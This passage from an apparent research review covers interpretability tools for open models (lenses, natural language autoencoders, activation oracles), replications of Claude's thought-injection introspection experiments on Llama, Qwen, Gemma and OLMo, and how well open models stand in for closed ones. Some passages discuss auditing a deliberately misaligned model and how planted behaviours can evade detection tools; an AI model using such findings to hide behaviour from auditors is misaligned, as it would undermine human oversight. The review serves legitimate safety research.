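Computing $J_\ell$ the straightforward way takes one backward pass for each entry in the output vector. That is 4,096 passes per prompt for V4-Flash and would be 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B, though software can batch them. This may be why the V4-Flash lens was fitted on only 25 prompts. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts*, the software also cut each prompt off at 128 tokens, so the whole fit used at most 3,200 tokens.

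The same developer made a second version of the lens with modified gradients. For V4-Flash, it holds the router fixed and multiplies the gradient of the always-on shared expert by four, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. The developer chose these settings because they gave the most readable words. That is a reasonable way to build a tool, but readable words are not necessarily accurate. With a fixed router, the lens also can't capture the jumps that occur when a token switches experts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the method an easy upgrade to the logit lens but notes that it shows which concepts are present and little about how the model computes them.

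A natural language autoencoder replaces the SAE's list of features with ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Kantamneni, kitft and colleagues use one language model that turns an activation into a description and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The better the rebuilt vector matches the original, the more information the description must contain. They report in the abstract that automated auditors equipped with the tool outperformed others at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

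The largest open model with a trained version has 70 billion parameters. *NLA Models*, by kitft, lists a 71-billion-parameter describing model and a 47-billion-parameter rebuilding model for Llama 3.3 70B. The rebuilding model is probably a copy of Llama cut off at layer 53 of 80, since the activations come from that layer and the model is about two thirds the size of the describing model. With the same recipe, the full R1 would need helper models totaling more than a trillion parameters, which is a likely reason nobody has released a version for it.

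kitft reports in *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* that the descriptions recover about 75% of the variance for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, measured on its own training data. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports that the share recovered rose from 53% to about 78% during reinforcement learning. A good SAE recovers more, but a few sentences are much easier to read than a hundred feature labels.

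An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes using one to recover a secret word from a model that hints at the word but never says it. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used its oracles on their 27-billion-parameter models.

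Activation oracles can give convincing answers for the wrong reasons. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested public oracles for Qwen3 and found that many answers were too vague to check, and that the oracles confidently made up details when asked for specifics. Some apparent successes came from the oracle inferring the nearby text from the activation and paraphrasing it. Natural language autoencoders could have the same weakness, since describing the surrounding text is one way to help rebuild an activation. A simple control is to give a language model the text without the activation and see whether it answers equally well.

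Good results on models with planted behaviours call for similar caution. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 1-billion-parameter models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched how often the models showed each quirk, then tried to find the quirks with oracles, steering and both lenses. Success depended heavily on the training method. Quirks learned from the outputs of a model with a different architecture were usually much harder to find. If Kimi or DeepSeek models learned some of their behaviour from Claude's answers, these tools may have particular trouble finding it.

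## Repeating a closed-model result on open models: the introspection experiments

Fonseca Rivera and Africa had to train their models to notice steering. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reported that some Claude models notice it without such training and can sometimes name the concept involved. Lindsey works at Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on Claude, because it requires adding a vector to the residual stream. Several groups have tried it on open models instead. Two used Llama 3.1 405B, and one reports that the effect replicates while the other reports that it doesn't.

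### The result on Claude

Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words. He recorded Claude's activation just before its reply to "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average activation for other words. Claude then read a short conversation in which a researcher explains that they can inject "thoughts" into its neural network and will do so in half the trials. After Claude replies "Ok.", the researcher asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" Lindsey steered one layer with the word's vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, from just before this question to the end of Claude's answer.

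Another Claude model judged the answers. A successful answer had to claim an injection, name the right concept, make the claim before mentioning the concept, and be coherent. Naming the concept is weak evidence on its own, because steering a model towards bread makes it likely to say "bread" anyway. The claim is more interesting, since a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of an injected thought. Requiring the claim to come first excludes answers in which the model infers the injection from its own strange output. In one such answer, Claude denied detecting anything, abruptly mentioned amphitheaters, and then reversed its denial.

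Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four conditions in about 20% of trials at the best setting, a strength of 2 at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. None of the production Claude models claimed an injection in 100 trials without one. The 20% is the best result from a search over layers and strengths, so it is probably a little too high. It is also imprecise. If Lindsey ran each concept once, it represents ten successes in 50 trials, with a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

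Adding the same vectors while Claude answered unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make it answer yes more often. Random vectors had much less effect than concept vectors. Opus 4.1 detected none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it detected 9 out of 100. The words it named in those trials had no discernible pattern, and Lindsey suspected that it made them up even when it had really detected something.

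### The attempts on open models

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post, applied all four of Lindsey's conditions and found no successes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested many more concepts on the same model and on Qwen3-235B and reported a broad replication. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tried different prompts on Qwen3-235B and traced the mechanism in the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

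Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) changed the design in *Latent Introspection* by steering Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it read an earlier exchange, then removing the steering vector before asking about the injection. The model could therefore detect the injection only through traces in its attention cache.

| Study | Model | Layers | Strengths | Precision | Concepts | What counts as success | Result |
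|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Best about two thirds through | 2 | — | 50 | Claims an injection, then names it, coherently | About 20% of all trials; 0 false alarms in 100 |
| LessWrong post | Llama 3.1 405B | 84, then 70, 90 and 100, of 126 | 5 to 18 | 8-bit | 2 | Same as Lindsey | 0 of 400; 0 false alarms in 80 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 20 to 90 of 126 | 7 to 10 | — | 821 | Claims an injection | 4.3% to 31.7% of coherent answers; 0 false alarms in 50 |
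| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 20 to 90 of 94 | 3.5 to 6 | — | 821 | Claims an injection | 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent answers; 0 false alarms in 30 |
| Macar and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 75 of 94 | 4 | — | — | Claims an injection, coherently | Higher than Gemma; no false alarms with three of seven prompts |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 37 of 62 | 4 | — | 500 | Claims an injection, coherently | About 39% of all trials; no false alarms |
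| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21 to 42 of 64, all at once | 20 | — | 9 | Probability of "yes" | 0.3%, or 39.9% with an explanatory document |

A dash marks an unconfirmed value. Strengths are not comparable between studies because each one multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model, the layer and how the researchers made the vector.

### Zero out of 400 and 31.7%

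Most of the apparent conflict over Llama 3.1 405B comes from the choice of layer. The post's experiments started at layer 84 because it is about as deep in Llama, relative to the model's size, as the best layer is in Claude. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama claimed an injection in 31.7% of its coherent answers for injections at layer 30, but in only 4.3% at layer 70, the lowest rate among the eight layers they tested. The post therefore covers a part of the model where Lederman and Mahowald's positive study also found very little, and it reports no test of the early layers.

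The two studies also counted different things. The 31.7% includes every coherent answer that claims an injection, whichever concept it names. The nearest equivalent to Claude's 20% is the share that also named the right concept, which was 12.9% at layer 30 and 0.7% at layer 80. Even this measure is more generous than Lindsey's, because the grader accepted related words, such as "weather" for lightning, and the rates don't depend on whether the model claimed an injection before naming the concept. The total also excludes incoherent answers. If 40 of 100 answers are coherent and 5 of those succeed, Lindsey's method gives 5%, while Lederman and Mahowald's gives 12.5%.

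The post's 400 trials covered only two concepts, love and text in capital letters. The author repeated each concept 20 times at five strengths, apparently with two versions of the prompt. The trials are good evidence about those two concepts at the layers tested, but detection rates vary widely between concepts. In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues found rates of 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments". As an extreme example, if 13% of concepts always worked and the rest never did, two chosen at random would both fail 76% of the time. The author picked concepts that had worked on Claude, but they might not work on Llama.

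Strength may have mattered too. The author found that below a strength of about 11, Llama's answers were coherent but didn't mention the concept, and above it they were nonsense about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama lost almost all coherence at 11. If the vectors in the two studies were of similar length, three of the author's five strengths were too high to be useful. The author also couldn't rule out that running the model in 8-bit precision affected the results.

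Both findings can therefore be true. Llama often claims to detect an injection when the vector enters at an early layer, but it seldom names the concept. With injection at later layers, it apparently never meets Lindsey's full standard. The post tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training in models the size of the largest Claudes. That goes beyond the evidence, since Llama and Claude also differ in their training data and probably in size and architecture.

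The positive results need some caution as well. Lederman and Mahowald's absence of false alarms rests on 50 trials with Llama and 30 with Qwen. If a model gives no false alarms in $n$ trials, the true rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level, which is about 6% for Llama and 10% for Qwen. The 4.3% at Llama's layer 70 could thus be no more than its ordinary rate of false alarms. Their peak of 53.9% for Qwen is also uncertain, because the section of the paper on their second experiment gives rates of at most 36.6% for the same unmodified prompt. The Llama figures are consistent between the two.

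Macar and colleagues improved detection by suppressing gate features, which push a model towards answering no. The post says they did this "on Anthropic models", but they used only open models: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and Lindsey was a co-author, which may explain the confusion. The mistake affects the post's argument, which goes on to suggest that Anthropic's training weakened these features in Claude. This is possible, but no one seems to have published a search for gate features in Claude. The post also suggests that the gate might be the refusal direction, but Macar and colleagues found that the gate features in Gemma kept working after they removed that direction.

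### Why the wrong guess is usually "apple"

Open models let researchers look for patterns across thousands of failures. When Qwen reported an injected concept but named the wrong one, it answered "apple" in 75% of cases (3,542 of 4,733). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, so they guess a common, concrete word.

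Qwen's habit is partly explained by the 97% probability it gives "apple" when someone simply asks it to name a word. That explanation doesn't work for Llama, which gives "apple" 0.01% and favors "cloud". Claude shows a hint of the same habit. Lindsey mentions in a footnote that "apple" and "elephant" were the most common false alarms from a version of Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals.

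Lederman and Mahowald's argument is that a model with access to the injected concept should make wrong guesses that are close to it in meaning. But their grader counted close guesses as correct, so the remaining wrong guesses were bound to be unrelated. The concentration on one word is still striking, and three other experiments support their conclusion without depending as much on that rule:

- They replaced the model's "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Bread." At Llama's layer 40, this raised correct naming from 8.1% to 17.4% but detection only from 28.7% to 36.5%. The models still gave no false alarms when there was no injection.
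- They stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. Naming therefore seems to depend on a continuing push towards the word.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35.

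Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a greater ability to identify the injected concept. They asked their model to pick it from a numbered list of nine. The model chose correctly 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". With the best prompt, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a maximum of $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. Choosing from a list is easier than naming a concept unaided. Lederman and Mahowald object that the earlier steering may simply have made the right option more probable, without the model recognising anything.

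Both groups found signals inside the models that were weaker or missing in the outputs. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which the model had coherently denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, then fell near the end. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64 before dropping sharply. Anyone who sees only the text, as users of Claude do, would count these trials as failures.

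### The effect of preference training

Researchers can use an open model's checkpoints to find when the ability appears during training. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published checkpoints from after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. The first two checkpoints often reported an injection when there was none. The DPO checkpoint was the first to detect some real injections while almost never reporting false ones.

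They then fine-tuned the supervised version in several ways. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a negative number means the model reported an injection more often when there wasn't one than when there was.

| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detection minus false alarms, in points | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Official supervised version | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Official DPO version | +9.8 | 3.5% |
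| Their own DPO on pairs of answers | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Supervised training on the better answers only | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

The contrast between better and worse answers seems to be the important part, since training on the better answers alone didn't help. The subject of the data mattered little. The score was still positive after leaving out any one subject area, or after training on any one alone.

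This finding agrees with Lindsey's on Claude, where none of the base models scored above zero after he subtracted false alarms. The open checkpoints narrow down when in training the change happens, at least for OLMo. But the effect is small, and much of it comes from fewer false alarms. Preference training may teach a model to answer no by default, and an injection may then disturb that default.

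### Tracing the circuit in Gemma 3 27B

Macar and colleagues looked for this default directly. They did the detailed work on Gemma 3 27B because it has public transcoders. They describe a chain with several steps:

1. The injected vector enters the residual stream at layer 37.
2. In the next few layers, a very large number of features become more active as the injection gets stronger. Macar and colleagues call these evidence carriers. Some relate to the concept, such as a geology feature for "granite", and others respond to interjections and changes of topic.
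3. The evidence carriers suppress a much smaller group of gate features between layers 45 and 61. Without an injection, the gate features are active and push the model towards "No".
4. When the gate features are quiet enough, the model says that it has detected something.

They tested the chain by changing its parts. When they returned the 200 strongest gate features to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed values into a run without an injection made the model report one up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate feature. In the base model, that gate feature responded much more weakly to injections, which fits the OLMo results.

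Removing the refusal direction raised detection at a strength of 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a trained bias vector to every run raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not seen in training, with no false alarms. The researchers take this as evidence that models can do more than they normally show. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they trained the vector on correct answers to the same question, which may have taught Gemma part of the skill, although the layers that matter stayed largely the same.

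No one seems to have traced the same circuit in a model above 200 billion parameters. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found something similar in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, but in attention heads. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens and asked the model which token it was, or whether nothing had been injected. They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so they needed no judge. A group of 32 heads controlled whether the model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported.

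Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head or attention layer mattered much in Gemma. This may be compatible with Zou and colleagues' result, because removing components one at a time can miss an effect spread across 32 heads in several layers. Zou and colleagues' task also requires the model to find a location, which attention is well suited to doing.

### Introspection or a reaction to something odd

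In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that models can detect injections but dispute that this amounts to introspection. In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that reacts to anything unusual would score as well as one that monitors its own activations.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and wants to relate everything to it, with nothing injected. Given the same two options that Claude had, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also often reported an injected thought when only the text had been manipulated. The researchers then gave the models a third option, that the text had been manipulated. Llama performed near chance and mostly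 chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also passed the two-option test and failed the three-option test.

Other controls support the same conclusion. Lederman and Mahowald asked steered models whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, which they couldn't know. At many layers, the models said yes about as often as when asked about themselves. At layer 30, where detection was best, Qwen steered at strength 6 also said in 29% of coherent answers that it could feel its hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates are lower than its detection rate at that layer, so the researchers still believe some of the effect is real.

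They had earlier taken the gap in detection rates between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence of "direct access" to internal states. They withdrew this claim after finding that a longer version of the question about the model itself also produced few detections at early layers. Prompt length had caused much of the gap. A short version of the question about another model still gave lower detection rates in many cases, but it used an unfamiliar format, and they no longer put much weight on this result.

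In small models, a general tendency to say yes may account for the whole effect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured how much an injection raised the score of "Yes" over "No" on both the question about injected thoughts and a control question. The two increases were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The paper adds that Claude Opus 4 is much larger and may not have this problem.

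Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly is not an alternative to introspection. In their view, a report counts as introspective if it depends on an internal change, doesn't pass through the model's own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Their controls are also evidence against the models detecting only the size of a disturbance. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, the models found the position less often than chance. However, they didn't test whether their models could tell an injection from a misleading prompt.

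Much of this disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Lindsey requires the model to represent something about its own state, but says this may be only that a thought was unusual in its context. By that standard, a model that registers an internal anomaly and reports it would qualify. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's states as its own. They suggest checking whether the relevant feature responds to several kinds of internal abnormality, whether the model uses it for other purposes, such as expressing doubt, and whether it can be separated from simple cues like the size of an activation. Researchers can run all three checks on Gemma 3 27B with the tools Macar and colleagues used.

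The LessWrong post *Introspection or entropy?* repeated the experiment on several open models. It accepts that models sometimes report an injection accurately and that the injection causes these reports, but doubts that the models meet Lindsey's stricter conditions.

### What the open models show about Claude

The replications make it unlikely that Lindsey's result is specific to Claude or Anthropic's software. Independent groups have reproduced the basic effect in Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, which report an injection more often when there is one. The open-model work also suggests predictions about Claude that Anthropic could check. When Claude names the wrong concept, it should often choose a common, concrete word. Its middle layers should lean towards "yes" in some trials where it answers no. It should also have features that promote "No" and become less active during an injection.

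These results don't establish that Claude works the same way. Opus 4 and 4.1 may reach 20% through a different circuit, or through a similar one in a different place. Claude's best layer is about two thirds of the way through the model, while detection peaks about a third of the way through Qwen3-235B and a quarter of the way through Llama 3.1 405B. Part of that difference may come from how success is measured. Counting only answers that name the right concept, as Lindsey does, puts Qwen's best layer at 70 of 94, much closer to Claude's. But few of Qwen's answers were coherent around that layer, so this peak is less reliable.

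The results on open models also don't show that Claude would fail Singh and colleagues' test. In the comments under the post about Llama 405B, the author and a critic discuss a similar question and agree that the decisive experiment would have to run on Claude. Only Anthropic can run the full test on Claude, but anyone can run part of it through the API, because the condition with the misleading prompt involves no injection. If Claude often reported an injected thought after reading that it was obsessed with bread, its reports would be less trustworthy than the 0 false alarms in 100 suggest. If it never did, the result would be harder to interpret without the injected trials for comparison.

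### A checklist for replications

The following steps would have prevented much of the confusion over Llama 3.1 405B, and they also apply to other closed-model results.

1. Score the original success criterion exactly, then report each of its parts separately. A table with the rates for claiming an injection, naming it, doing so in the right order and staying coherent would have shown at once where the Llama studies agreed.
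2. Search the whole depth of the model in coarse steps before concentrating on a few layers. The best layer in a closed model is only a starting guess.
3. Express the strength relative to the length of the activation, as Zou and colleagues did, so that others can compare it. Find the strength at which answers become incoherent and test several values below it.
4. Use many concepts with a few trials each, including the original ones. Fifty concepts tried eight times take as much computing as two concepts tried 200 times, and reveal much more.
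5. Choose the layer and strength on some concepts and report the result on others.
6. Give the rate over all trials as well as over coherent answers.
7. Run at least 100 trials without an injection. Add random vectors of the same length, questions in the same format whose answer must be no, and a prompt that produces the same oddity through text alone.
8. Try several wordings. A document explaining how introspection might work raised the accuracy of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' main model from about 50% to 70%, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 75% to 38%.
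9. Publish the grading prompt and check a sample by hand or with a simple word search. Lederman and Mahowald found their own grader too lenient in places and switched to matching words in one experiment.
10. State the precision of the weights and repeat the main setting at a higher one if possible, particularly after a null result.
11. Test the base model too, if the developer has released it. A base model that also passes would suggest that the effect doesn't come from post-training, or that the test is too easy.

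## Measuring whether an open model explains a closed one

The introspection replications tested one result, and only Anthropic could check it on Claude. Researchers would also like a general way to tell how well an open model can stand in for a closed one before they spend months studying it. Some already use open models this way. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) takes an answer from a closed model and uses a smaller open model to work out which parts of the prompt account for it. This saves many API calls, but it explains the closed model only if both models rely on the same parts of the prompt.

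Chlenski and colleagues measured how often that holds. Their main tests need nothing from the closed model except log-probabilities.

### Why an API is enough

As the first section showed, the difference between two log-probabilities depends only on the model's last-layer vector $z$ and the vectors $u_t$ that belong to the two tokens. The scores of the rest of the vocabulary cancel out, so it doesn't matter that the APIs in this study returned only the 19 most likely tokens. For a question with the answers "true" and "false",

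$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}) = z \cdot v.$$

The log-odds $\ell$ is the projection of $z$ onto the direction $v$, multiplied by the length of $v$. If the API gives "true" a probability of 0.90 and "false" 0.06, the log-odds are $\log(0.90/0.06) \approx 2.7$.

Now suppose a researcher deletes one sentence from the prompt and asks again. The vector changes from $z$ to $z'$, and with $\Delta z = z - z'$ the log-odds change by

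$$\Delta\ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \lVert \Delta z \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta z$ and $v$. Chlenski and colleagues call $\Delta\ell$ the sentence's attribution. A deletion can move the vector a long way and leave the answer alone, if the movement is at right angles to $v$. An API user can measure $\Delta\ell$ but can't separate the size of the movement from its angle.

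### Four kinds of fidelity

Each fidelity score is an $r^2$, the share of variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. In the table, $S$ is the open stand-in and $T$ is the target.

| Fidelity | What it compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | $r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T)$ over many questions | Log-probabilities from both |
| Attribution | $r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$ over many deletions | Log-probabilities from both |
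| Mechanistic | The size of $\Delta z$, its angle to $v$, or the attention weights in both models | Internals of both |
| Cross-level | An internal signal in $S$ with the attributions in $T$ | Internals of $S$, log-probabilities from $T$ |

Choosing $r^2$ amounts to testing a simple kind of equivalence. Suppose the target's last-layer vector were a linear transformation of the stand-in's, $z_T = A z_S$, and the transformation also matched the two answer directions, $A^{\top} v_T = c\, v_S$. Then

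$$\ell_T = A z_S \cdot v_T = z_S \cdot A^{\top} v_T = c\, \ell_S,$$

and the same would hold for attributions, so both scores would be 1. A low score rules out this relation between the models but leaves open looser kinds of similarity.

In an invented example, two models receive three sentences about a lighthouse and the question "Is the lighthouse still in use?" Both output "true", with log-odds of 4.0 for the open model and 4.2 for the closed one.

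| Deleted sentence | Open model: log-odds left | Attribution | Closed model: log-odds left | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers built it in 1874. | 3.9 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Its lamp guides ferries in every night. | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| The coastguard replaced the bulb last spring. | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

If the log-odds on two more questions are −3.0 and 1.0 for the open model and −3.5 and 1.5 for the closed one, prediction fidelity over the three questions is 0.99, but attribution fidelity over the three deletions is 0.10. Anyone who studied the open model would conclude that the answer depends on the ferries, while the closed model relies on the bulb. The attribution correlation is negative ($r = -0.31$), and squaring hides the sign, so $r$ is worth reporting as well.

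The models could have similar internals and still differ in this way. Suppose $v$ has length 1 in both models and deleting the ferry sentence moves the last-layer vector by 10 in each. If the cosine between that movement and $v$ is 0.32 in the open model and 0.05 in the closed one, the attributions are 3.2 and 0.5, because the vector moves equally far in both models but in different directions relative to $v$.

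### What Chlenski and colleagues measured

The eleven models were:

- Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters
- Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick
- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1
- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

The researchers ran the four Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B on their own hardware and reached the other six through APIs. They counted all six as closed, but three are Llama models with published weights, so only three of the eleven models are closed in this report's sense.

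BoolQ consists of true-or-false questions about a short passage. In WinoGrande, a model fills a blank with one of two options. In ANLI, it decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RACE is a four-option reading test. For each prompt, the researchers deleted each sentence in turn, including those in the instructions and the question itself, and recorded the new log-odds. On BoolQ, they made 27,516 deletions across 3,270 prompts. They also deleted single words, testing a random 10,000 of the 476,154 possible deletions on BoolQ.

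The table gives the median over pairs of models. ANLI and RACE have more than two answers, so the researchers used a version of $r^2$ that handles several numbers at once. As a result, scores can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| Median | BoolQ, sentences | BoolQ, words | ANLI, three rounds | WinoGrande | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.443 to 0.531 | 0.224 | 0.791 |
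| Attribution | 0.451 | 0.168 | 0.265 to 0.308 | 0.152 | 0.334 |
| Attention, averaged over heads and layers | 0.904 | 0.801 | 0.948 to 0.950 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| Attention in one model with attributions in another | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.011 to 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.044 |

Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. On BoolQ, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451 across all 55 pairs, including GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and one Llama with another. The medians were 0.669 and 0.404 for pairs of an open model and one behind an API, which are closer to the question here. The best pair was Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.956 and 0.826, which is unsurprising for two models from one developer with very similar histories.

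Noise doesn't explain the fall to 0.168 for single words, because the fall was just as large for pairs of models that the researchers ran themselves, which give identical results every time. Two models may both rely on a sentence but differ in which of its words matters most.

### Why attention agrees and predicts so little

On BoolQ, an open model's attention explains only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions, so an attention fidelity of 0.9 may not be strong evidence that models work alike.

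This is partly because attention weights can't be negative, while a sentence can push an answer either way. When compared with only the size of the attributions, average attention explains about 20% over all deletions and 12% to 14% on sentences from the passage. That is still low, given that researchers often treat attention as showing what a model uses.

The size of $\Delta z$ is a better predictor. On passage sentences it explains 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, so looking inside an open model gives some idea of how much a sentence affects another model. Open models agreed much less on the angle of $\Delta z$ than on its size, with median agreement of 0.201 and 0.843 respectively.

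The 0.843 overstates how similarly the models treat the passage, because deleting an instruction moves every model's vector a long way, whatever the model does with the passage. On passage sentences alone, the figure is 0.599, and the figure for the angle is 0.137.

### How much of the agreement is real

Two models could score above zero on attribution agreement even if neither responded to the content. Chlenski and colleagues estimated this baseline by shuffling one model's attributions among sentences with the same role, the same position and the same answers from both models. The median score after shuffling was 0.175. Nearly all of it came from the question, since deleting the question moves any model away from its answer. On passage sentences the baseline was 0.017, against an observed 0.404, so the agreement about passages depends on their content.

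The researchers ran everything five times to estimate how much noise limits the agreement between two models. Between runs, GPT-4o's attributions correlated with each other at 0.953 and GPT-4.1's at 0.958. Noise therefore limits the $r^2$ between these two models to the product of those correlations, 0.913, and no other pair had a lower ceiling. Correcting every pair for noise raises the median $r^2$ only from 0.451 to 0.455.

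Gemini gave identical results in all five repeat runs, but these correlated at only 0.925 with a run from about two months earlier, presumably because Google had changed the hosted model. Fidelity scores for closed models should therefore be reported with the date they were measured.

The scores also leave out some of the most confident answers. When a model is almost certain of "true", "false" may not be among the 19 tokens the API returns, and the researchers dropped those cases. For pairs involving GPT-4.1, this removed a quarter of the deletions. Filling the gaps with an extreme value instead lowered the median score between open and hosted models from 0.404 to 0.165. The researchers attribute the drop to the filled-in values, which is convincing because those values were 15% of the data for GPT-4.1 but 81% of its variance. But this means nobody knows how well attributions agree where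 the closed model is most confident.

### Agreement within one answer

The finding that models agree on the answer but not on the reasons depends partly on how agreement is measured. BoolQ mixes questions whose answer is true with questions whose answer is false. Any two competent models give positive log-odds to the true group and negative log-odds to the false group, and the gap between the groups produces a high $r^2$ even if the models have nothing else in common. Attributions are differences between two log-odds for the same question, so the gap cancels out and doesn't raise their $r^2$.

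| BoolQ questions | Prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is true and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is false and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Within one answer, the gap mostly closes, and among questions that both models get right, it reverses. When two models agree on an answer, each predicts the other's confidence rather poorly and predicts which sentences matter somewhat better. The last two rows need careful interpretation, because selecting questions that both models answer correctly also narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself lowers $r^2$.

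This weakens the contrast between the two scores, but attribution fidelity is still only moderate, between 0.43 and 0.56 in every row of the table. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a stand-in. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 over the 55 pairs, so the model that best predicts a target's answers is usually also the best match for its attributions.

Chlenski and colleagues say that a language model wrote most of the two appendices containing these checks and the case study below, and that people then checked and edited them. The code is public, so others can repeat the analysis.

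### Qwen 2.5-14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o

Averages hide large differences between prompts. The researchers therefore asked whether they could tell from the open model alone when to trust it as a stand-in. They defined its support on a question as the largest amount by which any one sentence in the passage favours its answer. This can be computed without the closed model, and in the lighthouse example it is 3.2.

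They ranked the BoolQ questions by the support of Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open stand-in for GPT-4o among the models they ran themselves. Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential passage sentence 82% of the time on the top third of questions and 47% of the time on the rest. On the top third, guessing would give 29%, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would give 63%, so a good part of the 82% can be reached without a model.

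The pattern held for all six hosted models, with agreement of 76% to 86% on the top third of questions and 43% to 53% on the rest. It also held when Llama 3.1 8B was the stand-in. Two hosted models agreed with each other about as often, 78% on Qwen's top third. On those questions, then, a 14-billion-parameter model explains GPT-4o about as well as another commercial model would.

Filtering by confidence didn't help, because the stand-in and the target were no more likely to share a top sentence on questions where the stand-in had large log-odds. This held for all twelve combinations. A model can assign high probability to an answer that depends on several sentences together.

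This filter has two weaknesses that matter for safety research. The stand-in, Qwen, answers "true" to more than 80% of the questions the filter selects, and one sentence usually states the answer to such questions. When Qwen answered "false", often because the passage doesn't mention something, the match was 53% to 68% on the top third. The filter also fails on the closed model's mistakes, which are often what people want to explain. When the closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, they shared a top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even on the top third.

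### Changing the instructions instead of the passage

Chlenski and colleagues also replaced the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input, with ten alternatives written by an optimisation program. They measured how each model's log-odds shifted on 400 ANLI questions.

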